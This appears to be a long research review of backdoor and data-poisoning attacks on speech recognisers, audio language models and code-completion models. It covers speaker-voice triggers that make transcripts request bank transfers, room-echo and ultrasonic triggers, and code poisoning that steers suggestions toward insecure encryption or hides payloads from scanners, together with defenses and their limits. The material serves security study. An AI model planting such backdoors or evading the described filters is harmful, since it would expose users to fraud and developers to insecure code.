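| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The detector almost completely stopped the noise trigger, but it can't remove a trigger that is a property of the speech itself, such as speaking rate. It lowered the attack success rate of the speaking-rate trigger to 55% in Qwen2-Audio but left it at 100% in MiniCPM-o. Changes in volume hardly worked as triggers, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the audio encoders are not very sensitive to loudness.

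The accent made little difference on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Models with the accent backdoor answered 53% of requests in the chosen accent and about 45% of those without it, so the training had mostly weakened their refusals in general. The speaking-rate trigger was much more reliable on the same collection, with an attack success rate of 99.4% and a false trigger rate of 2%.

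#### Why one click was not enough

The component tests by Fortier and colleagues, described earlier, also show that the kind of trigger an attacker needs depends on the payload. One typewriter click at 0 dB was enough to change the predicted emotion, age or gender of a speaker. To replace a whole transcript, the team had to repeat the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, because each click mainly affects the audio close to it and every word had to be overridden. Bartolini and colleagues needed only one sound because they added a phrase at one end and left the other words unchanged.

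This also helps explain what happened when Fortier and colleagues froze a backdoored encoder and trained the rest of the system on clean data. They compared each recording's representations with and without the clicks, using a similarity score where 1 means the two point in the same direction. For the transcription backdoor, the score was 0.62 at the encoder's output. After the newly trained connector, it was almost 1, and the attack failed. For the emotion backdoor, the score after the connector was 0.93, and the attack partly survived. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clean data strongly contradicts a false transcript, whereas one recording can plausibly sound either afraid or angry.

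The siren backdoor of Yun and colleagues survived similar retraining for transcription. Much of the difference is probably due to the payloads. Fortier and colleagues needed the later components to produce one exact sentence, which clean training did not teach them to do. Yun and colleagues only needed the encoder to discard the speech, and later components can't recover information that never reaches them. A developer who reuses a downloaded encoder is therefore better protected against an attack that produces a chosen false transcript than against one that only makes transcription fail.

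Keeping one component clean offers little protection if the others learn from poisoned data. With a clean, frozen encoder, the other two components still learned the transcription backdoor with 91% success. The poisoned recordings were also hard to find. Fortier and colleagues tried a standard method that sorts training examples into two groups by their representations, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form their own group. The groups mostly followed the speakers' gender instead. Sorting into four groups did isolate the poisoned recordings, but the team found that number by trial and error, which a defender couldn't do without already knowing which recordings were poisoned.

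### Playing the trigger aloud

Bartolini, Lin, Fortier and their colleagues all added or altered their triggers with software. In a real attack, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound before it reaches the model.

Koffas and colleagues tested their 21 kHz tone on an Android phone that ran a poisoned command classifier. When home cinema speakers played the tone, the attack success rate stayed above 80% at distances of up to a metre. When a laptop played it, the rate was high only if the phone was right beside the laptop. Either way, the backdoor worked only in silence, because normal speech drowned out the tone. An attacker with this equipment could fake a command in a quiet room but could not reliably change how the phone classified a spoken one.

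Researchers have since found ways around the limits of ultrasound. According to Bartolini and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the audible-range traces that certain ultrasonic signals leave in microphone recordings. The attacker can then activate the backdoor with ultrasound, even though the poisoned recordings contain none. Ultrasonic commands can exploit the same effect in assistants without a backdoor, but that is a separate problem. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) instead kept its triggers within the range that ordinary phones and laptops can play. Its attacks on wake-word and speaker recognition succeeded 98.2% of the time with digital triggers and 81.0% of the time in physical tests. The trigger had less than half the power of the background noise.

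Room echo also distorts a trigger, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, turned this distortion into the trigger. They used the room impulse response, which describes the series of echoes that a room returns after a very short sound such as a clap. If h(k) is the strength of the sound arriving k steps after the original, speech s in that room becomes:

```
recorded(i) = Σ_k  h(k) · s(i − k)
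```

An attacker can apply this formula to training clips on a computer. When the victim later speaks in the chosen room, their voice picks up the trigger echo, so nobody has to play an extra sound. Chen and colleagues report that the trigger went undetected by human listeners and by software that checks whether a voice comes from a live person. The attack only works in a place whose acoustics the attacker can measure or imitate.

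Xin and colleagues tested a natural sound as a trigger in real conditions, and report a high attack success rate when people spoke over summer cicadas. The conditions were unusually favourable because the poisoned training clips were also recordings of people speaking over cicadas.

Yun and colleagues provide the best physical evidence for a modern speech model. They placed two loudspeakers on opposite sides of a laptop microphone, each a metre away, and played speech from one and the siren from the other at similar loudness. The backdoored model got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 99.9% when software added the siren. A clean model got 24.8% wrong in the same loudspeaker test, so the siren's noise caused only a small part of the errors. A backdoor can therefore disable transcription across a room, but making a large model write a chosen sentence is harder. Krčo and colleagues avoided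 the playback problem by using the voice of the person speaking as the trigger.

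## One person's voice as the trigger

In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London described an attack that uses one person's natural voice as the trigger. They call it a speaker-activated backdoor and say it is the first of its kind. The attacker has access to the model only during fine-tuning, for example as a dishonest supplier or an insider, and needs a few minutes of the victim's recorded speech. Such recordings are easy to find for politicians, chief executives and journalists.

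### Converted voices and emotional speech

Earlier attacks also used voices as triggers, but relied on voice conversion, software that makes a recording sound like another person while keeping the words. In *VSVC*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that recognise command words. They converted a few training clips to a chosen voice and gave them a false label. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate averaged almost 97% across four networks. They also tied three voices to three different commands in one network, which worked best when the voices were clearly different.

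Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Fake the Real*, reached attack success rates above 99% using speech converted to a target's voice as the trigger. In a speaker-recognition network, new converted clips set off the backdoor at least 92% of the time, but the target's own unconverted speech never did. The network had probably learned to react to traces of the conversion software as well as to the voice, so an attacker would have to convert the live audio too.

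A speaker-verification model can also expose the attack before training by checking whether each voice in a dataset is the expected one. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts only part of each clip.

A person can produce an emotional trigger without any software by putting on a tone of voice. *EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) describes a suspect who speaks in a certain tone so that a police system identifies them as somebody else. The team relabelled some acted recordings of the chosen emotion as the speech of one target person. A neutral tone had the highest attack success rate, 98.9%, but it is an impractical trigger because people speak that way most of the time. A sad tone reached about 94% in English.

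*EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) changed the emotion with software instead, and achieved a success rate above 99% with only 50 to 60 poisoned clips. Anger and happiness needed the fewest clips, probably because they differed most from the mainly neutral speech in the rest of the data. In the audio language models tested by Lin and colleagues, an emotional trigger worked more than 90% of the time with only 3% of training examples poisoned. But anyone can sound angry or sad, so an emotional trigger can't single out one victim.

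### Training a model to single out one speaker

A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so its training does not encourage it to treat one voice differently. Krčo and colleagues changed this by first making the speaker's identity more prominent inside the model, then linking one identity to the payload.

The speaker phase used audiobook readings by 251 people. The team attached a small temporary classifier to the audio encoder. The classifier averaged the encoder's output over a whole clip and predicted which of the 251 people was reading. Training minimized:

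```
loss = transcription loss + 0.3 × speaker-identification loss
```

The transcription loss preserves the model's ability to transcribe speech. The speaker-identification loss, usually −log p, is high when the classifier gives the correct person a low probability p. A blind guess among 251 people gives p = 1/251 and a loss of 5.5, which adds about 1.7 to the total. At p = 0.9, the addition is only 0.03. Training can reduce this loss by changing the encoder so that its output separates voices more clearly. The team then discarded the classifier, so the finished model has the same structure as the original. They trained audio language models in a similar way, to write a label for the speaker.

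In the payload phase, the team trained the model on recordings of the target with false transcripts and recordings of other people with correct ones, so that only the target's voice would trigger the payload. The team used two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning model. The cloned speech raised the attack success rate on Whisper-medium from 72.6% to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two added at most one percentage point.

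All the tests used real recordings of the target from sessions that were not in the training data. This rules out the problem Ye and colleagues ran into, because a model that reacted only to artificial speech would have failed these tests.

#### Fixed phrases and changed meanings

The speaker phase was not necessary when the payload was a fixed phrase. With equal training, the attack success rate was 83.5% with the speaker phase and 84.9% without it. However, the speaker phase did help hide the backdoor. Without it, the false trigger rate was 2.5% instead of zero, and the word error rate on audiobooks was 5.4% instead of 4.2%.

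The speaker phase mattered much more when the payload depended on what the target said. The model had to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not", and transcribe everything else correctly. It did so in 35.0% of suitable clips with the speaker phase and 12.6% without it. An untampered model scored 3.4% on the same test through ordinary transcription errors. The false trigger rate was 1.6% with the speaker phase and 4.0% without it, but the rates varied too much between training runs for the difference to mean much.

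Krčo and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to output a fixed phrase in response to any feature that marks the target's voice. To reverse a sentence's meaning, it must combine the speaker's identity with the grammar of each new sentence. The training signal for this rule is also weak, because a false transcript differs from the true one by only one or two words. Even when the team gave those words 50 times the normal weight in the loss, the attack failed about two thirds of the time.

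Measurements inside the model support this explanation. Even without the speaker phase, a simple classifier could use the encoder's output to tell the target from other people with about 98% accuracy. But the target's identity was a minor part of the representation. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation along the direction in which the encoder's outputs varied most, compared with 72% after both phases.

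The team then tested whether this representation causes the payload. They chose 16 clips of the target that triggered the backdoor only in the model trained with both phases. When they copied the output of one late encoder layer from that model into the other, the payload appeared for 12 of the 16 clips. Copying in the opposite direction, from the seventh layer onward, removed the payload. So the two models had learned the same fixed phrase in different ways.

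### Differences between voices and models

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced everything she said with a fixed phrase. The 90.2% for Whisper-medium is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so the weakest run reached only about 74%. Nvidia's Parakeet was more consistent, averaging 97.0% with no false triggers on other celebrities.

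Dench was an unusually easy target. On Whisper-medium, the attack success rate was 49.9% for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The gap was even wider in the audio language models (see the table of attack success rates).

| Model | Judi Dench | Average of the four other actors |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% |
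| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% |

The two Qwen models, the audio language models in the table, were also less selective. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud by other people, the version with 7 billion weights produced Dench's payload in 19.5% of clips and the smaller version in 26.1%. Whisper-medium and Parakeet never produced it. Qwen's high scores for Dench make the attack look better than it was, since any user could soon have noticed the fault. Krčo and colleagues think the written instruction given with the audio may weaken the link to the speaker, and that the payload phase may overwrite some of what the model had learned earlier.

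Larger versions of Whisper were more vulnerable. The average for the four other actors was only 25.9% in Whisper-small. Five targets from one collection of celebrity recordings are not enough to show which kinds of voice are easiest to attack.

#### People who sound like the target

A backdoor aimed at one person is less useful if similar voices also trigger it. For each target, the team chose the 16 other speakers whose voices were most similar by a standard numerical measure and tested 20 clips from each. Whisper-medium with the Watts backdoor produced the payload for 10.9% of these clips, and 10 of the 16 speakers triggered it. Other speakers almost never triggered the Sheen backdoor.

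In Dench's case, the larger model was more reliable but less selective. Whisper-large produced the payload for 7.2% of clips from similar speakers, compared with 2.8% for Whisper-medium. In a test of 16 speakers with Dench's accent, two people caused all 22 false triggers on Whisper-large. The similarity score alone didn't predict which speakers would set off the backdoor, so an attacker could easily miss these speakers in testing.

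#### Noise, echo and telephone audio

Background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech lowered the attack success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and moderate room echo lowered it to 83.5%. Limiting the audio to the 300 to 3,400 Hz range of a traditional telephone line lowered it to 53.2%. The model probably identifies her voice partly from frequencies outside that range.

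The three runs behind the telephone average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread that large is possible only if the backdoor almost completely failed in one run and worked more than half the time in the other two. An attacker targeting phone calls would need to test each trained model on telephone audio before releasing it.

### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

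In the bank-transfer test mentioned earlier, the backdoor added a request for $5,000 to the end of whatever Dench said. The harm occurs only if the speech model inserts the request and an AI agent without a backdoor carries it out. Krčo and colleagues measured the two steps separately.

Whisper-medium inserted the request into its transcripts of 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the figures were 77.4% and 3.3%. The next table shows how often the agent made the transfer when the transcript contained the request, based on up to 32 such transcripts per training run.

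| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 87.5%, but its detailed results include a figure of 94.8%. GPT-4o's figure for Whisper transcripts is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points between runs.

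To estimate how often Dench's speech would lead to a transfer, one has to multiply the two rates. For Whisper-medium and Opus, that gives 0.932 × 0.823, or about 77%. For Qwen and GPT-4o it gives about 73%, although GPT-4o's execution rate was the highest in the table. The weakest pairing with Whisper, Claude Haiku, comes to 45%. Even that is enough for an attacker, because the victim will usually make more than one request. If each request is independent, the chance of at least one transfer in n requests is:

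```
1 − (1 − insertion rate × execution rate)^n
```

For Haiku this is already 83% after three requests.

The team gave the agents each transcript as the user's own message, and an agent that moves money should normally obey its user, so the agents' compliance doesn't show that they are easy to trick with hidden instructions. A more capable agent might question a sudden request for $5,000 after an unrelated sentence, but it would have the same reason to suspect a real customer who changed the subject.

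### Why the transcript does not reveal the trigger

A transcript doesn't record the speaker's voice, only the words. Suppose Dench asks for her balance and the recogniser adds the transfer request. An untampered recogniser would write the same text if she had asked for both. A program that checks only the text therefore can't tell the two cases apart, however capable it is. It could block every transfer, but that would also stop the genuine ones.

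Someone who reads many transcripts might notice that strange requests keep coming from one account. The text still wouldn't show whether a backdoor, a stolen password or the customer caused them. An audio language model may leave even less evidence, since it can act on speech without writing a transcript.

A voice activity detector can't help, because the trigger is the speech itself. A second, independent recogniser could expose an added request by transcribing the same recording without it. For payments, Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) recommends a simpler protection, which is to ask for confirmation through a different channel. A confirmation sent to the customer's phone, for instance, would show a transfer they never requested. A spoken "yes" would be less reliable, because it would pass through the same compromised recogniser.

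### Retraining and accuracy checks

The attack's main weakness is that further training on clean speech removes it from Whisper. Krčo and colleagues retrained backdoored models for two of the targets on correctly transcribed speech, using either European Parliament speeches or celebrity recordings, with and without the target. The table gives the attack success rates before and after retraining.

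| Model and target | Before | Parliament speeches | Celebrities without the target | Celebrities including the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

A company that adapts Whisper to its own recordings would therefore probably remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The danger is greatest for those who use a downloaded model unchanged. The Whisper result fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that clean training can erase a transcription backdoor even when the encoder stays frozen.

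Retraining is much less reliable for Qwen. Only retraining on recordings of the target removed the backdoor completely for both people tested, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't choose those recordings. Ye and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their small networks. Training on clean data roughly halved the attack success rate in a command recogniser but had little effect on a speaker-recognition network, even after 20 passes through the data. A voice trigger may last longer in models that need speaker information for their normal tasks, although two targets and one version of Qwen are too few to establish this.

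Buyers can also compare a model's accuracy with that of the original. The fixed-phrase backdoor roughly doubled Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS and raised it from 12.5% to 16.2% on speeches from the European Parliament. The backdoor that reversed meanings is harder to spot in a single transcript, but it nearly tripled the error rate on FLEURS, from 6.7% to 19.7%, which makes it easier to detect with an accuracy test.

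A backdoor in Parakeet would be harder to detect this way, because the model's word error rate rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of the three test collections. Legitimate fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings can also make a model less accurate on other speech, so a large increase in errors doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, though it is still a good reason to reject or retrain the model.

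### Disguising the speaker's voice

Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that listeners and software can't identify the speaker. Anonymising a recording before it reaches the speech model should remove the trigger. Krčo and colleagues tested two methods on the Patel and Watts backdoors. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN generates a new recording of the same words in a different voice.

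Both methods worked well against attackers who hadn't expected this defense. McAdams reduced the attack success rate to between 3.4% and 7.3% in Whisper-medium and between 9.6% and 12.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. ASR-BN reduced it to below 1% in both models.

The team then added anonymised recordings of the target to the payload phase. The attack success rate on McAdams recordings rose to between 74.0% and 99.1%. On ASR-BN recordings it was 52.6% to 64.4% in Whisper-medium and 84.2% to 90.5% in Qwen. Anonymisation therefore offers little protection if the attacker knows which method the victim will use.

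These adapted backdoors may no longer respond to only one person. ASR-BN is supposed to remove the speaker's identity, and Krčo and colleagues don't report how often the adapted models produced the payload for other people's anonymised speech. The models may have learned to react to the sound of the anonymiser. If so, the payload would appear for many users and the attack would be much easier to notice.

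## Code context as the trigger in completion models

Programmers can set off a backdoor without knowing it, as can speakers whose voice is the trigger. Every developer who encrypts data has to choose an encryption mode, and the line of code that sets it looks much the same in every program. An attacker who trains a model to react to that line doesn't need a secret phrase or access to the victim's computer. To target only one company, the attacker can add a second condition, such as the copyright notice at the top of that company's files.

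In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) developed both versions of this attack and tested them on two Python completion models. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million weights. The other was Pythia, an older design that ran in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. It is unrelated to the Pythia language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Both completion models were trained on 2,800 popular repositories (project folders) from the code-sharing site GitHub.

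### A weak encryption mode as the payload

Schuster and colleagues call the insecure suggestion the "bait", which here means the payload. Their main example was an encryption mode called ECB. A cipher such as AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the mode determines how it treats one block after another. ECB encrypts each block separately. CBC, a more common mode, first combines each block with the encrypted version of the previous one:

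```
ECB:   c_i = E_k( p_i )
CBC:   c_i = E_k( p_i XOR c_(i−1) )
```

Here p_i is a block of the original data, c_i is its encrypted form, and E_k is encryption with the key k. XOR combines two blocks bit by bit, and c_0 is a random block. Under ECB, identical blocks of data always produce identical encrypted blocks. If each salary in a staff database fills one block, someone without the key can still see which employees earn the same amount.

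ECB makes a good payload because it is a valid option that some programmers choose by mistake. The program still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes functional tests. The team tried two other payloads. One was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, whose name in Python is almost the same as that of a safe and very common option. The other was a low number of hashing rounds when a program turns a password into a key, which makes the password easier to guess.

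To build the poisoned examples, the team searched its code collection for lines that select an encryption mode. It inserted such lines into 800 ordinary files, always with ECB as the mode. The files had to be valid Python but did not have to work, because training does not run the code.

In a test on about 1,500 files, ECB was never the GPT-2 model's top suggestion before the attack. It was already among the top five in every file, so the attack only had to raise its rank. Afterwards ECB was the top suggestion in 100% of cases, whether the team fine-tuned a finished model on the poisoned files or only added them to the training data. Pythia was harder to steer towards ECB, which it put first in only 0.1% of cases even after fine-tuning, although the same method made SSLv3 its top suggestion 92.7% of the time.

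### Limiting the payload to one project

An attack on all encryption code is easy to discover, since anyone who asks the model to complete such code will see the payload. Schuster and colleagues therefore added a mark that identifies the target's files. It could be a copyright notice, an author's name, or a line that loads a module used only in that project. They trained the model on two kinds of examples:

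```
bad example:    target's mark + encryption line   →  ECB
good example:   encryption line without the mark  →  CBC
```

The good examples train the model not to produce the payload in response to the encryption line alone. In most of the attacks, a third group of files showed other, harmless uses of the same library, so that the model would not suggest an encryption mode every time the library was mentioned.

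A program chose the marks for each target by looking for up to three features that together appeared in at least 75% of the project's files and in fewer than 5% of other files. It searched only the beginning of each file because these models use only the text before the cursor.

A mark can be easy to overlook. In a small project called basicRAT, it was a standard line about text encoding followed by two line breaks and an empty comment, a pattern found in only 0.1% of a random sample of other files. Before the attack, the model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% in the project's encryption code and ECB, a less secure mode, 3.8%. After fine-tuning, it gave ECB 100.0%. In four unrelated files that also choose an encryption mode, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

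The team then repeated the attack on more projects, using fine-tuning on ten and poisoned training data on nine. The table shows how often the payload was the GPT-2 model's top suggestion. Before the attacks, every figure was 4% or lower.

| Payload | Attacker fine-tunes the model: target / other files | Attacker only adds training data: target / other files |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
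| SSLv3 | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| Too few hashing rounds | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can therefore confine the payload to one project almost perfectly. An attacker who can only add training data gets a much less selective backdoor, with a false trigger rate of 22% to 25%. That attack also took more effort. It used 3,000 bad and 3,000 good examples, with the mark repeated 11 times in each bad one. Pythia again behaved differently, putting SSLv3 first in 96.7% of the targets' files and 11.7% of others when the attacker poisoned only the training data.

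The attacks had little effect on the model's normal performance. Before the attacks, the GPT-2 model included the correct completion in its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time. Attacks that fine-tuned the model lowered this to between 91.1% and 92.4%, and those that poisoned its training data left it unchanged.

The larger test was somewhat artificial because the team inserted encryption lines into existing files and chose the marks from those same files. A real attacker has to predict what will appear in files not yet written, but this is probably a minor obstacle because copyright notices and module names rarely change.

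### Hiding the payload from filters

The insecure code is visible in the poisoned files in these experiments, so a developer can look for it with a static analysis tool, which searches source code for known flaws without running it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the attack with a different payload, code that fills in a web page unsafely. One existing rule in the scanner Semgrep found all the poisoned files.

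They then designed two attacks to avoid such filters. The first, Covert, moves the whole poisoned example into a docstring, a block of documentation that Python doesn't execute. Scanners usually skip docstrings, but the model learns from them like any other text. A developer can still find the payload by searching the whole file, including docstrings, for the insecure phrase.

The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves out the most suspicious word of that phrase, which was "render" in the web page example. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned example. Each copy has a different random word, which appears both in the gap and in a harmless line earlier in the example. From these copies the model learns to repeat whatever word is in the harmless line in its suggestion. In a real program that line already contains "render", so the model copies it and completes an insecure phrase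 that the poisoned examples never contained.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks on CodeGen, a family of open-weight models from Salesforce. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, and tried four kinds of security flaw with 40 unfinished programs for each. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the model's first 10 (or 50) suggestions contained the payload. The table gives averages over the four flaws and three stages of training.

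| Attack | Payload in the poisoned data | 350 million weights, 10 suggestions | 350 million weights, 50 suggestions | 2.7 billion weights, 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (based on Schuster and colleagues) | In the code | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| Covert | In documentation | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | In documentation, with a word missing | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

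Moving the payload into documentation barely reduced the attack's success rate, but hiding one word of it, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved the rate. TrojanPuzzle also works only if the developer's own code contains the missing word in the right place. About 98% of relevant files met this condition for the web page flaw, but only 37% did for a flaw in database queries.

These percentages make the attacks look more effective than they would be in an editor that shows one suggestion at a time. They are not comparable with the 100% for ECB, which counted only the top suggestion. Even before the attack, the smaller model sometimes produced two of the four flaws. When it made ten suggestions, the average rate across all four flaws was 3.75% of the unfinished programs.

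Success also depended on how common the insecure code already was. The web page payload, which appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, was the hardest to teach. The two easiest payloads appeared 504 and 87 times. Like the ECB result, this suggests that an attacker does best by promoting a mistake that already appears in the model's training data.

A developer can defeat both hidden versions by deleting documentation before training or by scanning the model's suggestions, which contain the full payload. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) responded with CodeBreaker, described in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that neither static analysis tools nor GPT-4 itself recognises the flaw. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and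 colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 do recognise some of this disguised code.

### How many poisoned examples a code model needs

All these models are old and small. After fine-tuning, the smaller CodeGen model solved about 5% of HumanEval's short programming problems on the first attempt. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues measured 85.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 that newer ones have overtaken. Some researchers still use CodeGen to compare results with earlier work. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which traces bad suggestions back to poisoned training files, tests eight attacks on it.

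In the small models, the number of poisoned files apparently mattered more than their share of the training set, as in the later 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, TrojanPuzzle's success rate hardly changed (20.0%), and the other two attacks' rates fell by only about six percentage points.

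In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined this more systematically in code summarisers, which describe in a sentence what a function does. These descriptions can help a reviewer decide whether to accept a change to a program. The payload was a fixed sentence that falsely described the function as loading data safely. The trigger was an added line that had no effect on the program. An attacker can include such a line in code submitted for review, so the trigger does not have to occur naturally.

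The team fine-tuned three small models from 2021 to 2023, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on Java functions. With 10,000 training examples, one poisoned example had no effect, but ten gave an attack success rate above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger type. Almost all the increase came between three and nine poisoned examples. The false trigger rate stayed below 0.2% in CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

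Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and enlarged the training set. PLBART never learned the backdoor from sets of 100,000 examples or more. The next table shows the attack success rates for the other two models with 300,000 training examples and with all 454,451.

| Trigger line | CodeT5: 300,000 / 454,451 | CodeT5+: 300,000 / 454,451 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in every example | 82.9% / 2.2% | 61.1% / 2.9% |
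| Varied according to a template | 51.8% / 14.1% | 10.3% / 0.2% |
| Written by a language model to fit the code | under 2% / 0% | 49% / 0.02% |

With 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, the highest success rate was only 14.1%, although the paper's abstract describes this as successfully implanting a backdoor. Twenty examples were enough for a reliable attack in a training set two thirds as large, but only with some triggers. The point at which the attack stops working is uncertain because success rates changed erratically with the size of the training set. For the template trigger in CodeT5, the rate was 10% with 250,000 training examples and 51.8% with 300,000.

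The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than the percentage. One poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, but 20 in 200,000, the same 0.01%, produced working backdoors in CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with every type of trigger.

#### Trigger length and training settings

Longer triggers were easier to learn. The team added one to ten words or word fragments to a fixed trigger line. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate in CodeT5+ was 2.4% for the shorter versions and 29.6% for the longer ones. Rare words also helped, though less. A trigger that contained a symbol absent from the normal training data was almost never activated by accident.

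Batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, had a much larger effect. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. Wang and colleagues explain that a poisoned example determines the whole update in a batch of one, while clean examples dilute its effect in a larger batch. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of data, and the summaries got worse, so some of the protection may come from less thorough training.

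Most of the experiments, including those with 20 poisoned examples, used a batch size of 1. Developers who train with larger batches may be much less exposed than the headline results suggest.

More training sometimes weakened the backdoor. With five poisoned examples, the success rate of a fixed trigger in CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. The model had probably memorised the five functions and no longer responded to the trigger in new ones. Aghakhani and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained CodeGen for ten passes.

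Such details hardly matter at higher poisoning rates. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in CodeBERT, another small code model, for *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, a study of how to find poisoned examples. They tested three types of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

### Formatting style as the trigger in larger models

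Context triggers also work in larger models. In a 2026 study, Yan and colleagues rebuilt the Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks in 90 models from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, with 7 to 34 billion weights. Some models had an explicit trigger, and in others the surrounding code was the trigger. The team gave its scanner the first word or word fragment of the payload, and the scanner recovered the rest from 82 of the 84 smallest models. Models of this size had therefore learned the payloads, although the test does not measure how often a developer would see one.

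Tran and colleagues tested a trigger that consists only of code formatting. Many Python programmers use a tool that automatically rearranges spaces and line breaks in their code without changing what the program does. Of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluding those without code or outside contributions, 68% require contributors to follow a set style. The team chose the style of one such tool, Yapf, as the trigger because it is the most distinctive. An attacker could learn which style a target uses from code the target has published.

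The attacker must control the fine-tuning, and then republishes the model as a secure coding assistant. Ordinary models are not very sensitive to formatting, so Tran and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. It first learned to continue about 100,000 real programs, matching whichever of five formatting styles each program used. It then learned to write insecure code after Yapf-formatted code and secure code otherwise, using 13,638 to 32,706 examples per type of flaw. The first stage resembles the speaker phase that Krčo and colleagues used for voices, but it helped only modestly. On real programs that handle outside input, it raised the attack success rate from 87.7% to 90.9% and lowered the false trigger rate from 8.0% to 5.8%.

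The table shows how often the backdoored Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote vulnerable code with and without Yapf formatting.

| Flaw | Programs generated for the test | Real programs with similar tasks | Random real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
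| System commands an outsider can alter | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| Web pages that can run an outsider's code | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| Database queries an outsider can alter | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The attack succeeds most often in the first column, but those programs came from the same process as much of the training data. The middle column better reflects what a victim would experience, with success rates from 35% to 95%. The rates for random programs are lower, probably because many of them give the model no opportunity to introduce the flaw.

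The backdoor accounts for only part of the second number in each cell. The original model already wrote vulnerable system commands in 18.1% of the generated programs without Yapf formatting, and the backdoor raised this to 24.4%. Because such flaws also occur naturally, a developer who notices one bad suggestion has little reason to suspect an attack.

The same method worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, where formatted code led to vulnerable suggestions about 60 percentage points more often than unformatted code. Adding an instruction to avoid the specific flaw did not help. For missing input checks in the Qwen model, the attack success rate was 94.9% with and without the instruction.

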